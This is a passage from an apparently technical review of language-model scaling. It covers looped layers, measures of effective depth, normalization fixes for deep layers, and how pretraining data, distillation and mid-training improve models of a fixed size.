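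Vegesna and Dahal also trained language models with 4 to 128 layers on 1 billion tokens, keeping the width fixed and using a boundary operator every 8 layers. The loss was still improving at 128 layers. These are the deepest runs described here, but they don't separate depth from size, because going from 4 layers to 128 at a fixed width also multiplies the number of parameters in the layers by 32.

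### Reusing the same layers

Looped models, such as GLM-5.4, do separate the two. Looping can greatly extend the chains a model can follow. *SanSi* (2026) tests a looped model on puzzles in which each person says that another is lying or telling the truth, and the model has to decide whether the last person is truthful. A model counts as handling a given length if it is at least 75% accurate on chains of every length up to that one. The looped model handled chains of 3 statements with one loop, 6 with two loops and 11 with four, although it had trained on chains of at most 8. Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model with three times as many parameters, handled only 3 after the same training. Qwen3.5-4B did slightly better on a mixed set of other tests, so the looped model's advantage is specific to problems that need many steps.

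Loops are less impressive as a way to lower loss. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models that all ran 20 layers per token. Some had 20 different layers, while others ran a smaller block of layers two, four or eight times. This keeps depth and compute per token almost the same while reducing the number of parameters by up to 69%. They fitted the results with the Chinchilla formula, but replaced N with

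N_once + r^0.46 × N_rec

where N_rec is the number of parameters in the repeated block, N_once is the number in the other layers, and r is the number of times the block runs. Running a block four times multiplies its value by 4^0.46, or about 1.9. If repeating a block were as good as adding new layers, the value would be multiplied by 4.

For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters has about the same loss as an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. Models with fewer parameters therefore did worse at the same depth and compute per token. This is clear evidence, though only at small scale, that parameters still matter for loss. The exponent also depends on the design, and rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues improved the connections between loops.

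The results look different when researchers test knowledge and reasoning separately. Schwethelm and colleagues cite a study by Saunshi and colleagues (2025) in which looped models trained with the same compute did worse than ordinary ones on stored knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning. In Schwethelm and colleagues' own experiments, the differences in reasoning were too small and inconsistent to settle the question. They also mention two larger looped models, Huginn and Ouro, which have up to about 3 billion parameters and often match much larger ordinary models. However, each loop requires more training compute, so those comparisons show what loops can do for a given number of parameters, not for a given amount of compute.

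In the Meta paper *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) trained a looped MoE model with 1.3 billion total parameters and an ordinary one with 2.9 billion, using about the same training compute. They then varied the number of loops the smaller model ran when answering. In the table, Natural Questions is another test of factual recall, and scores are percentages.

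| | Looped, 1 pass | Looped, 2 passes | Looped, 4 passes | Larger model, 1 pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Relative compute per token | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| BBH | 18.6 | 26.7 | 31.5 | 29.8 |
| GSM8K | 10.5 | 30.0 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| TriviaQA | 18.2 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 39.8 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 13.8 |

With four passes, the smaller model roughly matched the larger one on the two reasoning tests but remained far behind on factual recall, as Tang's distinction predicts. But the smaller model was trained on only about 3 trillion tokens, compared with about 6 trillion for the larger one, so its size may not entirely explain its weaker recall. Its very low scores with one pass also exaggerate the benefit of looping, because it was trained to use several passes.

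The same table is evidence against the idea that size stops helping with reasoning. The larger model reached about the same reasoning scores in a single pass, with a third less compute per token. Parameters and loops can therefore partly replace each other, and the better choice depends on whether memory or compute is scarcer. In other runs, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi kept to one pass and increased the number of experts. Reasoning scores rose along with the overall average at all three active sizes they tested, from 0.3 to 1 billion parameters. Nakamura and colleagues had found that arithmetic scores eventually fell as they added experts, but they used a fixed amount of text, and their largest models were trained on much less text per parameter.

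Loops seem to have a ceiling of their own. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi describe their value with the formula

N_eff = N + κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/κ₂))

N_eff is the size of an ordinary model with the same loss, N_loop is the number of parameters in the repeated layers, R is the number of passes, and κ₁ and κ₂ are fitted numbers. Under this formula, the gain never exceeds κ₁ × N_loop, however many passes the model makes. The researchers fitted it to dense models with up to 8 passes and used it to predict the loss of models with 16. Its typical error was 0.009 nats, compared with 0.031 for a formula like Schwethelm and colleagues', in which the gain keeps growing. Because the formula with a ceiling predicted new data better than the one without, this is stronger evidence that the gain levels off than a good fit alone would be. The ceiling is higher for MoE models, probably because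 the router can send a token to different experts on each pass. If so, more total parameters would make extra depth more useful.

The best number of loops also depends on how much text is available. When Chen, Vegesna and colleagues trained on new text, the best number of passes through the middle layers was between one and two at every budget. When they went over the same 100 million tokens ten times, it rose from about one at the smallest budget to seven at the largest. Looped models also matched the best loss of ordinary models with less than half the compute. They think this is because overfitting comes from a model's stored parameters, and loops don't add any. A shortage of text would therefore strengthen the case for depth over size, although Kim and colleagues found that larger models can also keep improving on repeated text if developers tune the weight decay.

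Loops and written reasoning may work best together. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) compares a coding model that passes each token through its layers twice with a version that also writes out its reasoning. The gain from combining the two was larger than the sum of their separate gains. The paper suggests that writing divides a problem into steps, while the extra pass makes each step more accurate. If so, depth within a pass is still useful even when a model can write without limit, because the reliability of a long chain of reasoning depends on the accuracy of each step.

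## How much of their depth trained models use

Adding layers or loops lets a model take more steps in one forward pass, but a trained model may leave much of that depth unused. Tang's account of reasoning depends on effective depth, but the main ways of measuring it can give very different results for the same model.

### Measuring a layer's work

Researchers call a token's running total, to which each layer adds its output, the residual stream. Let h_l be the stream when it reaches layer l, and let u_l be what the layer adds. The simplest measure of the layer's work is its relative contribution,

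‖u_l‖ / ‖h_l‖

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. If the residual stream has length 20 and the layer adds a vector of length 2, the contribution is 10%. Direction matters as well. A layer that adds a vector pointing the same way as the stream strengthens what is already there, one that adds a vector pointing the opposite way erases some of it, and one that adds a vector at right angles writes something new.

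A small addition can still be important if later layers depend on it. To test for this, researchers skip one layer, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the addition of each later layer l changes:

‖u_l − u′_l‖ / ‖u_l‖

Here u′_l is what layer l adds when the earlier layer is missing. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, use these effects to calculate an importance e_l for each layer, then combine these values into a depth score, d = Σ(l × e_l) / Σe_l. If all the layers of an 80-layer model were equally important, the score would be 40.5. A lower score means importance is weighted toward the earlier layers.

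The third method, the logit lens, looks at predictions. A model normally predicts the next token from the residual stream after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same final calculation to an earlier state:

q_l = softmax(Norm(h_l) × W)

Norm rescales the state, W contains the parameters that score every possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into the probabilities q_l. Researchers then compare q_l with the model's final prediction p, usually using the KL divergence, Σ p × ln(p/q_l), which is zero when the two predictions are identical.

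Vegesna and Dahal define effective depth as the first layer after the divergence peaks where it is no more than a threshold, ε. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues set ε at 2 nats, which is a loose threshold. If the last layer gives a word a probability of 100%, an earlier layer passes once it gives that word 14%. They call the measure only a proxy, partly because it can't detect idle layers in the middle of a model.

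Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) use three other cut-offs in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* The first is the layer where additions to the residual stream switch from mostly erasing its contents to mostly strengthening them. The second is the layer where the KL divergence falls below half its maximum. The third is the layer where the five most likely tokens begin to overlap with the final five by more than 30%.

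For a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters working on GSM8K arithmetic problems, these cut-offs give effective depths of 17, 2 and 24 layers. (Hu and colleagues number the layers from zero, so their table has 16, 1 and 23.) The 2 probably comes from a fault in the measure, because the same rule gives 21 and 25 layers for this model on two other tests. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. Even without the 2, the model uses about three fifths of its layers under one definition and more than four fifths under another.

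*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports another measure, with values between 1.15 and 2.30 for models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers. Adding many outputs to a running total produces a low value at any depth, and the paper warns against reading a low value as proof of unused layers.

### Two halves of a model

Csordás and colleagues applied several of these measures to Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten GSM8K problems. The layers' relative contributions were steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, and almost none on how the model processed later tokens.

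Skipping a layer in the second half still changed the prediction of the next token about as much as skipping an earlier one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half builds up information that later steps can use, while the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token. The late layers are useful, but they don't seem to continue a chain of reasoning.

One test of what a deeper model does with its extra layers used simple linear maps to predict the internal states of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. States at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model resembled the middle of the other. This suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more layers instead of adding new stages at the end.

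Extra layers may still help. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models on a public leaderboard and found that deeper models generally scored higher, even after controlling for other differences in scale.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Hu and colleagues tested whether size, training or harder problems change this pattern. They compared Qwen 2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had trained further on long written solutions from its R1 reasoning model. The table gives effective depth on GSM8K as a share of all layers, first for the base model and then for the long-reasoning version. The two smaller base models are Qwen's math versions.

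| Parameters | Layers | Erasing to strengthening | Half-maximum divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 61%, 61% | 82%, 7% | 86%, 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 43%, 61% | 86%, 89% | 89%, 93% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 65%, 65% | 85%, 83% | 96%, 94% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73%, 67% | 91%, 88% | 94%, 92% |

The number of effective layers grows with model size, but their share of the total changes much less, rising slightly by the logit-lens measures. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters both have 28 layers. On two of the three tests, the first cut-off gives both base models an effective depth of 17 layers, even though one has nearly five times as many parameters. So a larger parameter count doesn't seem to increase effective depth unless the model also gets more layers.

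Training on long solutions didn't raise effective depth either. Two pairs of figures in the table show large changes in opposite directions, and the other pairs differ by at most six percentage points.

The long-reasoning models have no greater effective depth than their base models, which is evidence against the idea that post-training improves reasoning by making models use more of their layers. Hu and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to longer written solutions. Longer solutions can also add more computation than using every layer would. A model that uses 17 of its 28 layers could gain at most 65% more steps per pass by using all of them, whereas writing ten times as much text gives it ten times as many passes.

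The same explanation could apply to GLM-5.3, which improved on GLM-5.2 with the same architecture. If its effective depth also stayed the same, the improvement is not evidence for or against the idea that effective depth limits reasoning.

This argument has two gaps. DeepSeek trained these models on worked examples, so Hu and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.3. The measures also count how many layers do substantial work but don't assess how well they do it. Post-training could make the same 17 layers carry out a step more reliably.

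Harder problems didn't make the models use more layers. When Hu and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter base model, the half-maximum rule gave 61 layers for HellaSwag, 58 for GSM8K and 60 for AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Csordás and colleagues similarly found that the depth score didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or the number of linked facts in a question, although they had only 20 examples at each level.

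### Answers in a single token

Both groups averaged their measurements over all the tokens in an answer. That could hide the use of extra depth, because even a hard solution contains many easy tokens, such as punctuation and repeated names. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using problems with one-token answers. In a typical problem, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model must give Elizabeth's relation to Michael. The stories contain chains of 2 to 10 relationships, and the model cannot write out its steps.

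Tests of models with up to 14 billion parameters gave limited evidence that models use more layers on harder problems. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for easier problems than for harder ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference and did poorly throughout.

Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in a story and then restored the original internal state at a chosen layer and token to track when the information reached the end of the story. In longer chains, models generally began combining information in earlier layers, which left more layers for the rest of the computation.

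A model can also reach the answer in its intermediate layers and then fail to output it. On chains of ten relationships, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy when Curth and colleagues read the answer from intermediate layers, but only 10% at its last layer. The most likely next token at the last layer was often a blank line, like those on a worksheet. Curth and colleagues suspect this is partly because post-training had taught the model to expect a different prompt format.

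The intermediate results also don't always appear in the expected order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines questions that link up to four facts, looking for the earliest layer at which each intermediate name and the final answer can be read from the model's internal state at the end of the question. In four-step questions that Llama 3 got right, the final answer became readable at about layer 4 on average, and the first intermediate name only at about layer 19. If the model were working through the facts one by one, the intermediate name should become readable first. The model may sometimes recall a direct association between question and answer, in which case counting the facts in a question would overstate how many steps it took.

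*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* rules out this shortcut by using invented facts. Both Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine separately learned facts without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4o is almost certainly much larger, so more parameters alone evidently didn't solve the problem.

The Redwood Research results can't show whether size or release date better predicts what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, because developers don't publish the sizes of many leading models. A comparison like Li's test of factual recall, using open models of many sizes and ages, could separate the effects of size and release date.

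Training seems to influence how models use their depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was stronger when the models didn't have to predict the wording of the questions, perhaps because they no longer used layers to guess unpredictable text. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly failed to produce the same pattern. Curth and colleagues had more success fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia models on family stories, but the effect was strongest when they allowed the models to lose their general language ability.

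This may also explain why long-reasoning training leaves effective depth unchanged. A model that can write down every intermediate result gains little from learning to compute those results internally.

### Why later layers change so little

Part of the cause is the growth of the residual stream mentioned earlier. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers layers that each add an independent vector of length 1. After L layers, the residual stream has a length of about √L. After 64 layers, its length is about 8, so the next layer's addition is about an eighth as long as the stream. To overwrite what is there, the layer would have to produce an output eight times as large. A model could learn larger parameters in its later layers to do this, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages it.

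Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute the small contribution of deep layers to pre-layer normalization, a standard design choice. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size before processing it, but adds its output to the original, unscaled stream. Sun and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If the growth is exponential, very deep layers pass on their input almost unchanged.

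Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models. Removing a deep layer barely affected scores on the MMLU exam, whereas removing an early one could lower them sharply. BERT-Large, an older model that normalizes after each residual addition, showed the opposite pattern. The researchers also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalized, and the one that normalized as BERT-Large does showed the same pattern as BERT-Large. This makes it more likely that the placement of normalization is the cause.

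However, MMLU probably understates the value of deep layers for reasoning. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues, who found that removing half of a model's layers had little effect on its MMLU score but harmed its performance in mathematics.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varies only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, and finds that layers in the deeper models are less effective and more redundant. The deeper models also have more parameters, so adding parameters through extra layers didn't prevent the problem.

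Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) propose in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that these similar layers attempt roughly the same transformation, each with its own errors, and that adding their outputs averages the errors out. With ℓ layers, each contributes an error of about 1/ℓ. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their total is about √ℓ × 1/ℓ, or 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that comes from limited depth falls as 1/ℓ, halving when the number of layers doubles.

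The fit to the Chinchilla runs described earlier gave an exponent for depth of 1.2 ± 0.3, which is compatible with this prediction of 1. The internal states of Pythia models are also consistent with it. In deeper models, each middle layer turned the residual stream by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and the changes made by consecutive layers had little in common. They should have pointed in similar directions if the layers were following a smooth path towards the answer.

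Liu and colleagues then trained small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When the larger network's layers were unrelated to each other, the exponent was close to 1. When all its layers were identical, which produces a smooth path, the exponent rose to about 3 with enough training. They concluded that averaging is the most likely explanation for language models, but they can't rule out others.

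By this account, adding layers lowers the loss much as adding models to an ensemble does. It has diminishing returns and no threshold, and it mostly makes predictions more precise rather than allowing longer chains of reasoning. This account may also help explain the Chinchilla formula. If width and depth grow in proportion, the parameter count N grows as the cube of the depth ℓ, so a loss that falls as 1/ℓ also falls as 1/N^(1/3). Hoffmann and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.34 for parameter count, close to 1/3.

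A model could average out errors within each group of layers and still carry out a few distinct steps from one group to the next. Liu and colleagues also traced how a Pythia model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". An earlier group of layers retrieved information about the building, and a later group extracted the city.

### Making later layers do more

Sun and colleagues' fix, LayerNorm scaling, divides each layer's normalized input by the square root of the layer's number. This makes the outputs of later layers smaller and slows the growth of the residual stream. In a 130-million-parameter model, it reduced the variance at the last layer from as much as 175 to about 25. With this scaling, removing a deep layer did more damage, which suggests the deep layers had become more useful.

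The repair lowered the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model by 0.08 nats, with perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) falling from 17.02 to 15.71. It lowered the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.19 nats, from 2.69 to 2.50. The second gain is surprisingly large, because the published Chinchilla coefficients predict that even an infinitely large model would beat a 7-billion-parameter one by only 0.18 on the same amount of text. The comparison is rough, since the coefficients come from different text. Sun and colleagues also trained on just 20 billion tokens, fewer than three per parameter, so some of the gain may reflect a standard model that was still learning slowly.

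The benefit was much smaller in longer runs. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) compared LayerNorm scaling with MIDAS and LIDAS, two versions of growing a model during training. Both add layers four at a time by copying layers from the middle of the model, and they differ slightly in which ones they copy. The table shows results for 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The reasoning exercises are artificial tasks such as tracking the values of variables. All rows except the loss are scores out of 100.

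| | Ordinary | LayerNorm scaling | Grown, MIDAS | Grown, LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.96 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Closed-book questions | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.5 | 19.1 |
| Maths word problems | 13.8 | 11.0 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
| Reasoning exercises | 34.8 | 44.4 | 40.9 | 47.3 |
| Word problems after training on maths text | 23.3 | 17.8 | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| Exercises after training on maths text | 42.8 | 50.6 | 55.5 | 53.0 |

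All four models have the same size and depth, nearly the same loss and similar recall of facts, yet the grown models reason better and took about 23% less compute to train. They also make more use of their later layers. On one variable-tracking exercise, the ordinary model nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. These results are good evidence for Tang's view that reasoning can improve without more parameters, and they support the idea that effective depth is part of the reason.

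But effective depth can't explain all of it. LayerNorm scaling raised the score on the reasoning exercises by almost ten points even though, by Kapl and colleagues' measures, it made the model use its later layers less. Copying layers may also help by encouraging the model to repeat useful operations, as a looped model does. The advantage on word problems was also less durable, shrinking from 4.8 points to 1.3 for the LIDAS model after further training on mathematical text, although it remained larger in a smaller pair of models.

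At greater depths, LayerNorm scaling can be worse than no repair. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a method of the same name, compares models of up to 512 layers, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method and depth. With LayerNorm scaling, the loss rose beyond 96 layers, while ordinary models kept improving up to 256. An older method called DeepNet improved with each increase in depth, and LayerRoPE had the lowest loss throughout. Sun and colleagues had found that models with DeepNet's form of normalization failed to train at 350 million parameters and above, but they used the same settings for every method. A repair's apparent value therefore depends heavily on how well researchers tune the alternatives.

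Chen, Vegesna and colleagues used the 2-nat threshold to measure effective depth in models with the boundary operator and model growth described earlier. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, an ordinary deep model had an effective depth of 20 layers. Adding boundary operators without changing the number of layers raised this to 24, and also growing the model during training raised it to 36. Compute savings rose with effective depth in these deeper models.

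Adding the boundary operator to a shallower model still gave the 1.25-fold compute advantage, but it hardly changed effective depth. Either the operator helps in some other way, or the logit lens misses part of what the layers do.

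## What pretraining data and mid-training add at a fixed size

Most of the experiments on depth varied the model and kept the training text the same, but developers can also change the text without changing the model. If better text lets a 30-billion-parameter model match last year's 100-billion-parameter model, size can seem to have stopped mattering, even though the same text might have improved the larger model just as much.

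### More text and better text

The simplest way to improve a model of fixed size is to train it for longer. Using the coefficients printed in the Chinchilla paper, the predicted loss of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 0.10 nats lower after training on 18 trillion tokens than after 1 trillion. Which abilities improve depends on what the extra text contains. In Nakamura and colleagues' trillion-token run, for example, the extra web text helped much more with trivia than with arithmetic.

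*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measures the effects of better text and better model designs separately. Patel and Han combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newest text reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while newer recipes reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. The two gains were largely independent. If a developer splits a twelvefold reduction equally between parameters and tokens, as the Chinchilla rule suggests, the model can be about 3.5 times smaller.

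The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections start from scrapes of the whole web, and some use a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model's performance. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs the Chinchilla rule gives only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText had, so most of the gain probably came from the content of the newer text rather than its quantity. Some of the gain may be narrow, though, because picking pages for their effect on test scores tends to raise scores on similar tests.

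GLM-5's pretraining used about 700,000 times as much compute as the largest of the compute budgets Patel and Han tried. They suspect that filtering matters less for big models, which have room for both useful text and junk. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which can be worse than using more text of lower quality. But in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, junk cut the storage of rarely seen facts by a factor of 20, which suggests that filtering could still help a large model learn such facts. Those models were small too, so it remains unclear how much filtering matters at the scale Tang was writing about.

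Developers can also get more training data from scarce text by having a language model rewrite it. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists this among the advances in open training recipes and says it works better than repeating the original text for knowledge and mathematics. Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K3, tested this on an early version of Kimi K2, an earlier model, and published the results in 2025. The model correctly answered 23.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten rewritten versions. The number of parameters was the same, so training on the repeated original had evidently left some of the model's capacity for facts unused.

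### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the output of a stronger one (the teacher). In ordinary pretraining, a model is trained only on which token came next. Suppose a text gives the year a bridge opened as 1932. A teacher might assign 60% to 1932, 25% to 1931 and 10% to 1933. The student learns to match these probabilities by minimizing −Σ q ln p, where q is the teacher's probability for each possible token and p is the student's. It therefore learns from a single token which answers are nearly right, as well as which one occurred. If the developer can't see the teacher's probabilities, the student can train on text the teacher has written.

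Distillation can improve a small model more than reinforcement learning does. In DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME competition after large-scale reinforcement learning. The same base model scored 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on solutions written by R1, which has 671 billion total parameters.

That result shows that 32 billion parameters are enough to solve most of these problems. But the student reached that level with the help of a model about twenty times larger, and the reinforcement learning run suggests that it would have had difficulty doing so without that help. Kim and colleagues' 300-million-parameter student likewise needed eight models to write its training text. A company that stopped training large models could still serve good small ones, but it would have to get its teacher models from somewhere else.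 Distillation therefore supports Tang's claim much better for the model a company serves than for the largest model anyone needs to train.

### The Densing Law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how quickly small models catch up with larger ones. They trained a series of reference models and fitted a formula that predicts test scores from parameter count. They defined a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the model's actual parameter count. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. They found that the best density among open base models doubled about every three months, a trend they named the Densing Law. In the 2025 journal version, they revised the doubling time to three and a half months. At that rate, a developer could match a given score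 a year later with about an eleventh of the parameters.

Even if the law is right, size would still matter. Effective size is density multiplied by actual size, so at any density, a model with twice the parameters has twice the effective size.

The method also counts longer training as higher density. The formula assumes that reference models train on 1 trillion tokens, whereas developers now use tens of trillions. With the printed Chinchilla coefficients, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 18 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion, so its density would be about 10 without any other improvement. With the refitted coefficients, it would be about 3. Density can't be calculated for models trained on 18 trillion tokens if they have more than roughly 40 billion parameters with the printed coefficients, or 210 billion with the refitted ones,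 because no reference model of any size could reach their loss.

Factual recall hasn't followed the same trend. Li found that open models from 2026 recall obscure facts no better than models of the same size from 2023. Storage per parameter could not keep doubling at this rate, because three doublings from Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits would reach 16 bits, which is all the space that developers commonly use to store a parameter. The Densing Law is better understood as a trend in scores on popular tests, which developers can raise by training on more relevant text, than as a trend in how much a parameter can hold.

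*Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier efficiency measures, including density, for ignoring the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A model whose tokenizer represents a page with fewer tokens needs fewer forward passes to process it. For 52 open models, the paper instead measures how much each model could compress a text by predicting it, and divides the result by the logarithm of the FLOPs used per token. This measure can't show whether size matters, because its formula includes a constant chosen so that large and small models in the same series score about equally.

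Among 11 model series, Llama 3 ranked second on code but last on Chinese educational web pages, while DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked second on the Chinese pages and eighth on code. These differences probably depend heavily on what each developer put into pretraining, and a single density figure for either model would hide them.

### What goes into mid-training

Developers have a limited supply of the best mathematics, code and worked solutions. If they spread it evenly through pretraining, the model may forget some of what it learned from it while training on ordinary web text. So they save much of it for mid-training, near the end, and often lower the learning rate during this stage to help the model retain what it has just learned.

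Z.ai's 2025 technical report on GLM-4.5 describes pretraining on 15 trillion tokens of general text, followed by 7 trillion weighted towards code and reasoning. Mid-training then added 500 billion tokens of code, grouped by project so that the model could learn how files depend on each other, and 500 billion of synthetic reasoning text. The last 100 billion tokens were long documents and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Mid-training accounted for only about 5% of the tokens across both stages. During mid-training, Z.ai also lengthened the stretches of text that the model processed at once from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 128,000. Long stretches usually come last because they increase the computation that attention requires.

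Mid-training can have a large effect on reasoning. In Kapl and colleagues' experiments, further training on mathematical text improved the ordinary model's score on maths word problems more than any change they made to how the model used its layers.

### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Mid-training also affects how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen successful attempts if the model makes some. Suppose a model gets 16 attempts at each problem. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the model will solve fewer than 2% of the problems at least once. If mid-training raises the success rate to one in twenty, it will solve 56% of them at least once.

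Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested this interaction in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained models of about 100 million parameters from scratch, because outsiders rarely know what data released models were trained on. They used artificial word problems, which let them control the number of arithmetic operations in each problem and the setting of the story. Pretraining covered problems with up to 10 operations, and the hardest test problems needed 15 to 20.

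Reinforcement learning extended the models' abilities only when they practised on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining. On such problems, it raised the chance of finding at least one correct answer in 128 attempts by up to 42%, but it added almost nothing on problems that were too easy or much too hard. Models also needed some exposure to a setting during pretraining. A model that had almost never seen stories set in a school, for example, could not learn to solve problems with that setting through reinforcement learning, but it could if such stories made up about 1% of its pretraining text.

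The researchers then compared ways of splitting a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending most of the compute on mid-training worked best for problems just beyond the pretraining range, while a short mid-training stage followed by more reinforcement learning worked best for the hardest ones. This is good evidence that the stages depend on each other, but the models were all about the same size. A larger model might solve more problems without mid-training, in which case size and mid-training would partly substitute for each other.

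In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence in released models. They applied the same reinforcement learning to Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen improved steadily at mathematics, while Llama gained little and often repeated itself until it hit the length limit. They then trained Llama on 200 billion more tokens, mostly mathematical, at a constant learning rate, and on another 20 billion that included worked solutions, at a decreasing rate. After reinforcement learning, the new Llama model came close to Qwen. Long worked solutions improved its reasoning but could make the reinforcement learning unstable.

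The two original models had about the same number of parameters, so size can't explain why they responded so differently. We also can't tell from Z.ai's comparison of GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 how much GLM-5.3's extra post-training would have improved a base model with weaker mid-training.

### OpenAI's loss record

Developers seldom publish enough about their leading models for outsiders to separate the effects of training text from those of model size. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) is a partial exception. In it, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

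In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes about one year at the later rate.

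In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) welcomes the figures as rare evidence from a closed lab. But for a long time the losses did look like a plateau. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better by this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Anyone judging from those models in late 2025 could have concluded that pretraining was nearly exhausted, but that conclusion would have been wrong within months.

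OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It doesn't give the models' total or active parameter counts, the number of training tokens or the contents of the training text. The extra compute could have gone into larger models, longer training or both. A higher share of code in the training text could also have lowered the loss, since the test consists of code. The Chinchilla formula can't separate these possibilities, because its coefficients were fitted to models trained on different text and it requires parameter and token counts, which OpenAI hasn't given.

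In a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) more specifically suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity at once. On this account, larger training runs caused much of the sudden improvement, which reflects a delay at one company more than a new discovery. gw proposes this as the explanation that alternatives should have to improve on, but doesn't claim it is established. It fits the timing well, but even if it is right, a larger run could use more text with the same number of parameters.

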